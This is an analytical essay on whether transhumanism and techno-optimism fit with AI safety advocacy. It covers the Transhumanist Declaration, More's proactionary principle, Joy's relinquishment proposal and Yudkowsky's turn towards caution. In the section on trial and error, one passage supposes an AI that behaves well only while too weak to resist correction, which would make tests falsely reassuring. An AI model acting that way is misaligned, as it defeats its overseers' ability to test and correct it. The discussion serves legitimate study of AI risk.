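# Transhumanism, Techno-Optimism and AI Safety: Whether They Are Compatible, and What Transhumanism Requires

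## What transhumanism, techno-optimism and AI safety advocacy claim

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome ageing, disease, limited intelligence and similar constraints. Techno-optimism is the broader view that technology plays a key part in making the future better than the past. AI safety advocates argue publicly for measures, ranging from technical research to an outright ban, to guard against catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people who first warned of such a catastrophe were transhumanists, as are many who think that the warnings betray transhumanism.

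Much of the dispute is about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), which described machines that outclass the best human brains in practically every discipline, including practical wisdom and social skills. This breadth matters because a system better than people at research, planning and persuasion, unlike a program that can only beat them at chess, could change the world in ways that people could not easily reverse.

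Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) summarises an early account of why this is difficult, by the independent researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that a superintelligence would be enormously powerful at bringing about whatever its goals specify, and that simple rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, would have deadly unintended consequences.

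An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002 and ranked superintelligence high among the dangers. His 1998 essay had used nanotechnology in the hands of terrorists as its example of a threat to all intelligent life. Because the definition covers lost potential as well as death, a transhumanist can fear existential catastrophe both from an AI that kills everyone and from a complete and permanent prohibition that prevents anyone from ever becoming more than human. A delay of ten or fifty years does not meet the definition, whatever other harm it does.

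### Transhumanism and its Declaration

*The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) collects several definitions of transhumanism. The oldest is by Max More, a British-born philosopher who gave the word its modern sense in 1990. He applied it to philosophies of life that seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values". A 2003 version, from a list of frequently asked questions, omits acceleration and affirms that fundamentally improving the human condition is possible and desirable. Bostrom (1998), in a mailing-list message headed *Transhumanist Declaration*, had said more briefly that people can and should use technology to overcome their biological limitations.

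All of these combine a claim about what is possible with a claim about what is good. Only More's includes speed, and he does not treat it as binding. In his essay for the *Reader* he writes that transhumanism says "much about goals but nothing about specific means or schedules". He also denies that transhumanists must believe progress is inevitable or expect a future free of danger.

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), a one-page text by more than twenty people, is the closest thing the movement has to a shared creed. It grew out of discussions in the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded that year. Several people have revised it since, and the board of Humanity+ (the association's later name) adopted an eight-clause version in March 2009.

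The Transhumanist Declaration raises the possibility of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth (clause 1), and states the belief that humanity's potential is still mostly unrealised (clause 2). It supports wide personal choice over techniques such as memory aids, life-extension therapies, reproductive technologies and cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them later (clause 8).

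Clauses 3 to 6 deal with danger and how to govern it. Clause 3 says that there are realistic scenarios in which humanity loses most or all of what it values, and that "not all change is progress". Clause 4 calls for research, forums for debate and a social order able to carry out responsible decisions. Clause 5 lists the reduction of existential risks first among urgent priorities that deserve heavy funding, ahead of the preservation of life and health. Clause 6 says policymakers should weigh opportunities and risks together, respect individual rights and consider future generations.

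The remaining clause, clause 7, extends concern to the well-being of all sentience, including "any future artificial intellects". This gives conscious machines a claim to good treatment, but the clause does not address whether they have a claim to replace anyone.

Half of the Transhumanist Declaration concerns risk, so AI safety advocates can fairly cite it. But clause 3 locates the risks "especially" in the misuse of new technologies, and a misaligned superintelligence could do damage without anyone misusing it. Clause 5 has also changed from "existential risks" in the 2009 version to "risks of human extinction" in the 2012 version that More and Vita-More print. The narrower wording no longer covers a future in which people survive but their prospects are permanently stunted.

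The Declaration leaves open how fast to develop new technologies. Clause 4 calls for people to deliberate on "how best to reduce risks and expedite beneficial applications", which is sound advice unless the same technology promises the benefits and carries the risks, as superintelligence would if it could both cure ageing and kill everyone. The Declaration doesn't set a level of risk above which work should stop or say who bears the burden of proof. Max More's later proactionary principle places that burden on those who would restrict innovation, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued for putting safety first. Both positions are consistent with the Declaration's eight clauses, though neither follows from them.

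An earlier draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom, 1998), leaned further towards openness to new technology than the 2009 text. Its seven points, circulated for comment in March 1998, included the belief that people have a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage by being open to it than by trying to ban it. The 2009 text omits that sentence. The draft also called it tragic if great benefits failed to arrive because of "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", and tragic too if intelligent life went extinct in a disaster involving advanced technology. That passage objects only to "unnecessary" prohibitions, and the dispute over AI is about which prohibitions, if any, are necessary.

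Clause 8 also does not settle the matter in favour of developers, because it concerns what individuals may do with their own lives. Anders Sandberg, one of the drafters, defends a closely related right, morphological freedom, in his chapter of the *Reader*. He presents it as a negative right of consenting adults over their own bodies, meaning that nobody may force a change on them or prevent one they choose. A company that builds a superintelligence affects everybody, and most people have not consented. An argument from the freedom to alter oneself to the freedom to build such a system therefore needs a further premise.

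### What a techno-optimist has to believe

John Danaher, a philosopher in the law school at Galway, published a systematic analysis of techno-optimism in 2022 and restated it a year later. He defines an optimist as someone who thinks the good prevails over the bad during some relevant period, and a techno-optimist as someone who thinks technology plays a key role in bringing this about or maintaining it. In *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, Danaher (2023) distinguishes narrow optimism about one's own life from broader optimism about most humans or their posthuman successors, and both from optimism about the universe for all time, which he considers very hard to defend.

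Danaher rejects the more familiar idea that a techno-optimist is anyone who thinks technology makes things better, objecting that it doesn't specify better than what. He is responding to Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a transhumanist philosopher who calls himself a "positive pessimist" because he believes that life is mostly suffering and that technology relieves some of it. Danaher argues that transhumanism is more compelling when combined with techno-optimism in his own, stronger sense. This is a recommendation to transhumanists and does not describe all of them, since Sorgner is a transhumanist but not a techno-optimist in that sense. A person can also be a techno-optimist without being a transhumanist, for example by being grateful for antibiotics and central heating but having no wish to become posthuman.

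Critics of Danaher's definition object that it leaves out people who firmly expect technology to improve the world but have no opinion on whether good outweighs evil overall. The objection seems right for practical questions, because deciding whether to welcome or restrain a technology requires knowing what difference it is likely to make and how bad the bad outcomes are. Someone who thinks that a machine will probably enrich everyone, but that there is a substantial chance it will end the species, is not an optimist about it in any ordinary sense.

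Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist*, a popular summary of the 2022 paper, sets out how to defend techno-optimism. The defender must say which things are good, show that technology produces them, and weigh them against the harms. Longer lives and lower child mortality are the usual evidence. Danaher responds to the objection that people soon take each gain for granted by arguing that some goods, such as freedom from life-threatening illness, keep their value even after people get used to them. He responds to the objection that growth will exhaust the planet by arguing that technology is becoming less wasteful. For example, a drinks can took 85 grams of aluminium in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Optimism about the future is harder to defend because there are no data from the future.

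Danaher ends up defending a modest version of techno-optimism. He thinks people can build "the right institutions for generating, selecting, and creating material technologies", and that acting cautiously on this belief makes a good outcome more likely. "Selecting" implies turning some technologies down.

Techno-optimists claim that technology usually does good, or has done good on balance. This can be true even if some technologies do great harm, so a techno-optimist need not approve of every technology. The record of vaccines and electric light supports the general claim. It supports optimism about superintelligence only if people could notice and correct their mistakes, as they could with those earlier technologies. AI safety advocates deny that people could do this with superintelligence. A person can agree with them and remain optimistic about nearly all other technology.

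### The range of AI safety advocacy

AI safety advocates share a worry about AI more than a plan for addressing it. Their mildest proposal is technical research on alignment, tests for dangerous abilities, and ways to keep a system open to correction by its operators. This research does not restrict anyone, and a transhumanist can support it on the basis of clause 5 of the Declaration.

Regulation lets development continue but puts duties on developers, for instance to test a system before release or to report accidents. Transhumanists divide over regulation along ordinary political lines. Bostrom's *History* records that the extropians, the movement's early libertarian wing, favoured laissez-faire economics. The sociologist James Hughes advocates a "democratic transhumanism" in which government does much more to make new technologies safe and widely available.

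A pause stops certain work, typically the training of AI systems above a certain capability, for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition. A ban has no end date. In practice a pause can amount to a ban, because one that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe will never end if they never agree. Proposals also differ in scope. In a magazine article of 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up developments in AI, nanotechnology and genetics together, which would have ruled out most of the transhumanist programme. A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow gene therapy and narrow medical software. How much a transhumanist would lose from it depends on whether those tools can overcome ageing without the help of superintelligence, and on how many people die in the meantime.

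### Three questions about compatibility

People who ask whether transhumanism and AI safety are compatible may be asking whether the two sides' values conflict. The Declaration suggests they need not, because humanity has to survive to be enhanced. Their values conflict only given further commitments, such as caring only about people now alive or thinking that a universe of machines is as good as one with humans in it.

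They may instead be asking about policy, and then the estimate of risk has to stay fixed for the comparison. Two transhumanists with identical values will disagree about a pause if one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and the other at one in two, but their disagreement is about AI. They would disagree about transhumanism only if they gave the same estimate, agreed on how far a delay would lower the danger, and still drew opposite conclusions because they weighed the harm of waiting differently.

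Whether a person or a movement can support both transhumanism and AI safety is a historical and sociological question. Individuals clearly can, as Bostrom did when he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and introduced the concept of existential risk within a few years. Movements find it harder because they must agree on what to campaign for. In his essay for the *Reader*, More welcomed a clear-eyed view of risk but warned that a persistent focus on catastrophe can make it seem inevitable. Some outside critics see no tension and treat both outlooks as parts of a single ideology, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. None of this settles whether the two views are logically consistent, because people hold inconsistent beliefs for years and movements split over tactics while agreeing on ends.

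### Five transhumanist stances on AI

Transhumanists and people with similar views on AI fall into roughly five groups. The groups answer different questions, so a person can belong to more than one.

The first group thinks AI poses little or no existential risk and offers large benefits. It includes Ben Goertzel, a researcher on human-level AI who has served as president of Humanity+. He disagrees with advocates of a pause mainly about facts.

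Members of the second group concede that the risk is high but think longer lives and faster discovery justify taking it. Some add that superhuman AI will be built anyway, so it is better for careful developers to build it. They can agree with safety advocates about the level of danger and still reject the remedy those advocates propose.

Successionists, the third group, hold that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism for siding with humans. This dispute is about values and usually rests on the assumption that the machines would be conscious.

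The fourth group is the effective accelerationists, whose movement began online in 2022. They favour the fastest possible technological growth, including in AI, and often measure progress by how much energy a civilisation uses. Their most influential ally is the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

The fifth group wants to slow or halt the development of advanced AI. Yudkowsky is the clearest example. Much of the group's vocabulary comes from Bostrom's early work on extinction, though his own position on delay is less clear. Transhumanism is part of even this group's ideas, as well as its members' backgrounds. Yudkowsky has suggested raising the intelligence of living adults, perhaps by gene therapy, so that they might be able to solve alignment, though he admits this is unlikely to work in time.

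## The extropian case for freedom to innovate, 1988 to 2008

Extropianism is the transhumanist movement that formed around Max More in the late 1980s. More and his colleagues founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and it grew into the Extropy Institute, which held conferences and ran email forums on life extension, nanotechnology and AI. More used "extropy" to mean a system's intelligence, order and vitality, and its capacity and drive to improve. A 1995 Ottawa Citizen profile named the novelist Ayn Rand and the economist Friedrich Hayek among the movement's sources and said that members greeted one another with "Upward and Outward!"

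### Progress without a fixed end

More wrote a statement of principles for the movement and kept revising it. In the 1992 text, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reproduced, the first principle is "Boundless Expansion", and More looks forward to "infinite existence". By 1998, in *The Extropian Principles*, More was calling it "Perpetual Progress" and writing of "advancing without end". More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, wrote of "growing in healthy directions without bound". The wording became milder, but no version describes a point at which improvement would be complete.

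More had several reasons for this. He saw present-day humans as a stage between their animal ancestors and their posthuman descendants, and saw no reason for the process to stop with us. He thought a probing mind can always imagine a better self, so people can value who they are now without ever being finished. His political reason, close to Hayek's, was that no group of experts can understand a whole economy and society, so nobody can design a perfect one, and people do better by trying many arrangements and keeping what works. He therefore preferred "extropia", a set of "ever-receding stretch goals for society", to utopia. He answered the worry that endless growth would exhaust the Earth by arguing that a good economic system encourages people to conserve and find substitutes, and that space holds far more energy and materials.

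These are reasons to keep going, and most of them don't bear on how fast to go. They also give an extropian a strong interest in avoiding extinction, because progress without end needs somebody to carry it on. More wanted to "quicken" the evolution of intelligence, but he also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and wanted social change to be "radical in intent but cautious in approach", since changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. He hoped people would run many social experiments side by side, with the consent of those taking part. If one failed, the others would continue, and the people in them would learn from the failure.

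### Joy's proposal to relinquish research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became alarmed about the future after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. Kurzweil expected people to gain near-immortality by merging with machines. In his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy proposed that humanity give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines.

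Joy worried most about self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a microscopic robot can copy itself and spread. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Companies were developing these technologies for profit and had no commercial reason to publicise the dangers. An accident might be as bad as an attack. In the "grey goo" scenario, replicating machines escape from a laboratory and consume the biosphere, and Joy concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents". He also thought that computers would be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, and that he might be helping to build the tools for replacing humans with robots.

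Joy considered two other responses. Settling space would leave most people behind, and the same problems might follow the settlers. A defensive shield, such as the artificial immune system for the biosphere that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had suggested, might malfunction and attack the biosphere. That left relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which treaties against biological and chemical weapons later reinforced.

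The precedent of giving up anthrax is weaker than Joy needs, because a country that gives up genetic engineering loses medicines and crops as well as weapons. Joy admitted that the new technologies do not divide neatly into commercial and military uses, and that enforcing relinquishment would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. He never specified which lines of research should stop, so his critics could read the proposal as a ban on entire fields.

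### The replies of More and Kurzweil

More replied within weeks in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), arguing that relinquishment was unworkable and unethical. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them cures and military power, and governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. If conscientious people gave up the research, only those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition" would continue it. More concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster while working on defences.

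More considered genetic engineering an insignificant threat compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and he called for more thought about how to limit an independent superintelligence. He preferred that people protect themselves by absorbing each advance in computing into their own bodies and institutions, so that they would not face a separate race of machines. This would work only if human enhancement kept pace with the machines, and he gave no reason to expect that it would.

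More's ethical objection begins with Pascal's Wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might avert an infinite loss. He said Joy had biased his argument in the same way, by assuming that relinquishment would work and require little sacrifice. More thought it had practically no chance of success and would leave people to go on dying of curable diseases. He called ageing the "serial extinction of humanity". The phrase conveys how many people die, but ageing leaves survivors who can continue the search for a cure, whereas extinction would end that search along with everything else More valued.

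More also wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for someone who values the unfettered search for knowledge and growth, because "mere survival" is not enough. Most of his disagreement with Joy was about facts, such as whether a worldwide ban could hold, but this part would remain even if the two men agreed on every probability. More acknowledged that they probably differed in their basic values as well as their factual beliefs. He didn't say how large an improvement in the odds would change his mind, though it is hard to believe that no improvement would.

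Kurzweil (2000) was more conciliatory. In *Promise and Peril*, he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies and recalled that he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible, but he disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that nanotechnology, for example, resulted from a trend towards miniaturisation across thousands of unrelated projects, so nobody could halt it as a single field. Broad bans would only drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise.

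Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Researchers would agree not to build physical devices that can replicate in the natural environment, or would design replicators that need instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. He also proposed regulators, purpose-built defences and computer-assisted police surveillance. A ban on superintelligence alone might count as fine-grained by this standard, since it would leave the rest of computing alone. Max More accepted that such restraint could reduce accidents among people willing to practise it, but he didn't expect careless or malevolent people to comply.

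Kurzweil argued that people could manage the danger because they had managed computer viruses, replicators that had done damage worth "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and networks. To the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, he answered that society would respond far more vigorously to a replicator that did. That may be true, but the programmers who wrote antivirus software had years of harmless or merely expensive outbreaks to learn from, whereas the first serious outbreak of a deadly replicator might leave nobody alive to respond.

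### More's objections to the precautionary principle

Joy's essay was one target of a broader campaign. In 2004 the Extropy Institute held an online "Vital Progress Summit", whose keynote participants included Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. More's alternative to the precautionary principle came out of that summit. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require restrictions on an activity before scientists have established that it is harmful. The demanding version in the Wingspread Declaration calls for precautionary measures against any threat to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The milder version in the 1992 Rio Declaration applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and calls only for governments not to use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delaying cost-effective measures.

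More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, made six objections to this way of thinking:

- It assumes the worst case for the new technology and no disaster from going without it.
- It draws attention and money away from established dangers, especially natural ones such as infection and famine.
- It treats regulation as harmless, although rules that slow growth make people poorer and therefore less healthy.
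- It ignores the benefits of technology and holds synthetic chemicals to a stricter standard than natural ones.
- It makes innovators prove safety after its supporters have already portrayed them as reckless.
- It abandons the common-law approach, under which people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to the foreseeable risk.

More thought that a society which had always followed the principle would have no electricity, X-rays or chlorinated water.

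More's objections are strongest against the demanding version of the precautionary principle, which forbids every activity that might cause harm. Banning pesticides or vaccines may also threaten health, so the principle would forbid those bans too. The Rio Declaration's wording avoids this problem because it requires governments to consider cost and the seriousness of the harm. More called all versions inadequate, but some supporters of precaution meant something he could have accepted. *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes an "active" form of the principle in which people who identify a risk look for a safer way to get the same benefit.

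The appeal to common law fails for the largest risks. Liability deters a careless manufacturer because a court can make the manufacturer pay. Joy had cited an analysis by David Forrest, who pointed out that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should develop nanotechnology. In practice, a company might go ahead anyway, knowing that no court would be left to hold it liable after a total catastrophe.

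### The proactionary principle of 2004

More called his alternative the proactionary principle. The first draft has seven clauses:

1. People's freedom to innovate is valuable, so those who propose a restriction bear the burden of proof, and every proposal deserves close scrutiny.
2. Evaluate risks by the available science, not popular perception, and allow for common biases in reasoning.
3. Put known and proven threats to health and the environment ahead of hypothetical ones.
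4. Treat technological risks on the same basis as natural risks, and count the benefits of technology in full.
5. Estimate the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology and the costs and risks of the alternatives, including effects that are widespread or delayed.
6. Consider a restriction only if the potential impact has both significant probability and severity. Where the activity also brings benefits, discount the harm according to how feasible it is to adapt to it. Keep any restriction proportionate to the extent of the probable effects.
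7. When choosing among restrictions, put threats to human and other intelligent life before threats to other species, non-lethal threats to human health before purely environmental ones (within reasonable limits), and immediate threats before distant ones. Prefer the measure with the highest expected value, giving priority to more certain threats over less certain ones and to irreversible or persistent impacts over temporary ones.

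More later claimed in a 2005 lecture (published as More 2006) that the principle was "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". This fairly describes the clauses about evidence and costs, but clause 1 decides every unresolved case in the innovator's favour. More had complained that the precautionary principle illegitimately shifted the burden of proof, yet he shifted it the other way, on the ground that free experiment had done so much good in the past.

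### The revisions of 2005 and 2008

In July 2005 More issued version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which lists ten components, although its text gives the number as nine. Its preamble assigns responsibilities to people who develop and deploy technologies as well as to those who would restrict them. More also added practical advice on making decisions, such as appointing disinterested experts and a devil's advocate, considering the option of doing nothing, keeping the process simple, and hearing from everyone the decision might affect. It also requires decision-makers to set a date for reconsidering the decision.

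In November, More (2005) sent an "almost final" version of the principle to the extropians' mailing list. The most important change was to the priority for known threats over hypothetical ones. This had been a separate clause, but was now one of several criteria for choosing among ways to reduce side effects, so it seems less like a general reason to leave hypothetical risks alone. Some readers liked it because it gave them such a reason. In a post on the economics site Econlib (2007), a self-described sceptic about impending disasters called it one of the best parts of the principle. More also added a clause on trade-offs, recognising that people weigh the same values differently.

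*The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* kept ten clauses and still placed the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. In it, More now required that restrictions apply "as narrowly as possible consistent with being effective", and he favoured measures that people could carry out with the resources they had. Decision-makers were to revisit a decision late enough for conditions to have changed but "soon enough to take effective and affordable corrective action". He dropped the explicit priority for human and other intelligent life over other species. Like the 2004 draft, all three revisions put irreversible or persistent impacts ahead of temporary ones.

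### Applying the clauses to a ban on superintelligence

Suppose governments propose an indefinite worldwide ban on building superintelligence but leave narrower medical and scientific software alone. Suppose also that a superintelligence, if built, would have either a 0.1% or a 10% chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 million lives in the first case and 800 million in the second. The seven clauses of 2004 lead to different conclusions in the two cases, though not every clause depends on the probability.

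Clause 1 counts against the ban at either figure because it puts the burden of proof on the ban's supporters, but More set no standard of proof. If he meant proof that catastrophe will happen, nobody could meet that standard even at 10%, since everyone would probably survive. If he meant good evidence that the risk justifies the losses from a ban, a well-supported estimate of 10% could be enough, but one of 0.1% would be much less likely to be.

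Clause 2 concerns where the estimates come from. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so both figures must rest on theory, expert judgement and experience with weaker systems. A campaigner who chose 10% after watching a frightening film would violate the clause. So would a developer who chose 0.1% merely because no machine has ever killed everyone, since people often underrate disasters they have never seen.

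Clause 3 also counts against the ban at both figures, because cancer and malaria are proven threats and rogue superintelligence is hypothetical. The probability makes no difference unless new evidence turns the hypothesis into a known threat. This is a weakness in the clause, because a 10% chance of everybody's death is worse in expectation than many thoroughly documented medical dangers. The clause would also have more force if the two problems competed for the same money, but a ban takes few resources away from malaria clinics. It harms malaria patients mainly because superintelligence might have discovered a cure.

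Clause 4 supports both sides. If astronomers announced a 10% chance that an asteroid would wipe out humanity, governments would spend almost anything to deflect it, and most people would want them to act even at 0.1%. Because More's clause requires equal treatment of natural and technological risks, a lethal machine should be taken just as seriously. But superintelligence, unlike an asteroid, might also cure diseases, and the clause requires a full account of what it might do for people.

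The size of the risk matters greatly under clause 5. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, removing a 0.1% risk would be worth a delay of about seven weeks, and removing a 10% risk would be worth about 13 years. A ban that removed only half of the 10% risk would be worth less than seven years. This calculation leaves out future generations, whose loss would make the case for waiting far stronger, and assumes that no slower kind of medicine could defeat ageing. The clause also covers the risks of the alternative, which More in 2000 took to be secret work by people less responsible than those who had stopped.

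Clause 6 is the most favourable to the ban. Nobody disputes the severity of extinction, and a 10% probability is significant in any ordinary sense. Whether the smaller figure is significant is arguable, but airlines would ground an aircraft that crashed once in every thousand flights. If an activity has benefits, its harms are normally discounted according to how well people could adapt to them, but extinction gets no discount because nobody would be left to adapt.

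The requirement of proportion is harder to apply. In his preamble, More tells people to weigh both the probability and the magnitude of an impact, so a developer could not argue that a 10% chance of extinction leaves little to restrict because the "probable effects" are good. A 10% chance could therefore justify a ban if nothing milder would work. At 0.1%, mandatory testing or a short delay looks more proportionate. More (2006) also preferred industry standards and transparency to restrictions where such measures would be enough, and warned that global regulation could impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone.

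The criteria in Clause 7 conflict. The priority for immediate threats counts against the ban if superintelligence is decades away, but less so as superintelligence comes closer. The priority for more certain threats also counts against the ban, particularly at a probability of 0.1%. The threat to human life and the priority for irreversible harm count in its favour. Max More doesn't rank these criteria, but he does tell people to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, which favours an effective ban much more at 10% than at 0.1%. He also wrote the clause as a guide for choosing among restrictions, so on a strict reading it gives no reason to reject a ban if the only alternative is to do nothing.

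If the estimated risk were 0.1%, a proactionary reader would probably reject an indefinite ban and might accept testing. If it were 10%, they could support a ban without abandoning the principle, provided that the estimate rested on good evidence and the ban would reduce the danger. Max More could still object, as he had to Bill Joy, that a ban would not reduce the danger, but that objection is about enforcement.

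### Trial and error when an error could be fatal

More valued freedom to innovate partly because people learn from using it. He wrote that being proactive involves "learning by acting", and in the 2005 lecture he criticised the precautionary principle for assuming that people can work everything out from an armchair (More 2006). The technology writer Kevin Kelly took the idea further in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, a simplified version of More's rule on his blog, The Technium. Kelly argued that a technology's worst problems usually appear only after many people have adopted it. The makers of the first cars worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but no test on a single car could have revealed smog, suburbs or traffic jams. He therefore thought that people should try a new idea at once, keep testing it, compensate the injured quickly and find better uses for harmful technologies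 instead of banning them. The sociologist Steve Fuller later turned the proactionary principle against Bostrom.

This describes well how people learned to live with cars, but the process depends on most people surviving the mistakes. Someone must be left to notice the damage, work out the cause and redesign the product, and compensation requires a living victim and a solvent defendant. If the first superintelligence with the wrong goals killed everyone, no one could learn from the mistake. Joy had made the same point about replicating machines when he wrote of accidents that humanity cannot risk.

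A defender of trial and error can answer that developers could start with systems weaker than superintelligence, watch them fail and correct the faults before going further. How much this helps depends on whether lessons from a machine that people can switch off still hold for one they cannot. Joy doubted there would be enough warning, because the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication might come suddenly. More's method could work if the dangerous abilities arrive gradually and the failures look alike at each stage. But if a system behaves well only while it is too weak to resist correction, a long series of successful tests would give false reassurance. When More later applied his principle to AI, he and the futurist David Wood, who wrote *The rise of AI: beware binary thinking* (2023), disagreed about trial and error.

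The principle leaves more room for caution than Kelly's slogan of trying things immediately. Max More wanted people to anticipate before acting as well as to learn by acting, and he wrote that his principle "allows for" compensation and repair in place of prohibition, which is weaker than requiring them. The significance test, the discount for adaptation and the priority for irreversible harm all permit restricting a technology whose first serious failure would leave no chance to recover. The 2008 clause on revisiting decisions does too, because governments can lift a mistaken ban, but perhaps nobody could recall a superintelligence.

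More never required that experiments be survivable, though. He treated irreversibility as one consideration among several, and the person who raises it still has the burden of proof. Irreversibility can also count against a ban, because deaths from old age are irreversible too and would continue while the ban lasted. Extinction differs from these deaths because it would also stop the progress that More hoped would continue forever.

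## Transhumanists who put safety before speed, 1996 to 2015

Max More treated irreversible harm as one consideration among several. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who belonged to the same transhumanist circle in the late 1990s, came to think that it outweighed nearly all the others. Both still hoped for longer lives, greater intelligence and a posthuman future, and thought that superintelligence could bring them. But they concluded that reaching that future safely mattered more than reaching it soon, although Bostrom's main argument for this depends on a contested view of whose lives count.

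### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky at first wanted AI as soon as possible. He was a regular on the extropians' mailing list, where he, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) and others debated how to define transhumanism. In 2008 he looked back on those years in a series of blog posts, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. The series describes in detail how he changed his mind, but he wrote it from memory to illustrate how irrational beliefs take hold, and he admits that he has forgotten some of his reasoning.

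In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of these posts, he recalls thinking that nothing in life was more unfair than unequal intelligence, and that everyone, himself included, needed more of it. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that can improve its own design gets better at improving it further. He decided at once to spend his life creating one. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question for denial. He reasoned that he had needed intelligence to work out his own ethics, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence must "necessarily imply supermorality".

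Moral reasoning takes intelligence, as the comparison with the chimpanzee shows, but intelligence doesn't guarantee moral behavior. A competent swindler understands the prisoner's dilemma very well and uses that knowledge to cheat people. If intelligence did guarantee morality, speed and safety could never conflict, because the machine would work out what was right and do it, and every day without it would cause needless deaths. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky admits that in 1997 he still held a "mysterious view of morality", which did not explain why a clever machine would act morally.

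Yudkowsky first saw nanotechnology as a threat to the whole species in 1997 or 1998. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) recounts that his fellow enthusiasts were claiming defence against it would be easy, perhaps with unbreakable walls of diamond-like material. He replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. Until then he had thought that only individual lives were at stake. Instead of slowing down, he decided that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, so he kept his original plan and changed the reason for it. The *Guardian*'s *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that he once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". A deadline that close would have been a good reason to hurry, provided the AI was safe.

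In July 2000 Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the extropians' list, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They believed that, with enough effort, people could within a few decades build a program able to improve its own design. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that designers would have to make the machine benevolent by giving it the right structure of goals. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he did not fully see how wrong he had been until late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997. The institute later adopted the same warning, and Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm wrote that if a self-improving AI became too powerful to stop and its goals differed from ours, the result could be disastrous for humans and what they value.

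Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, says that Yudkowsky "dramatically changed his mind", but the change was narrower than the phrase suggests. By 2008 he had changed his mind about whether humanity could lose its entire future, and about whether a superintelligence would prevent that without anyone designing it to. He still thought that technophiles had mostly been right about the past. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying drugs that work. Mistakes of that kind are terrible, but unlike the loss of humanity's future, they leave survivors who can change the rules.

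### Life and health without an age limit

In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote a short essay presenting transhumanism as simplified humanism. He begins by noting that nearly everybody would save a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway line and cure a 45-year-old man with a disabling illness. He then asks about a 95-year-old dying of old age and a 120-year-old whose health is starting to fail. He argues that if life and health are good, they are good at those ages too, and that anyone who disagrees should say at what age they stop being good and why.

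Yudkowsky argues the same way about intelligence. If it is good to protect a boy from a brain disease that would lower his IQ from 120 to 110, it is also good to raise his sister's IQ from 110 to 120, provided there are no side effects. Anyone who denies this must hold that 110 is better than 120, and therefore that the boy's IQ should be lowered. He sets no upper limit on any of these goods. Physics may limit how long anyone can live, but that doesn't settle the moral question of whether a longer healthy life would be good if it were possible.

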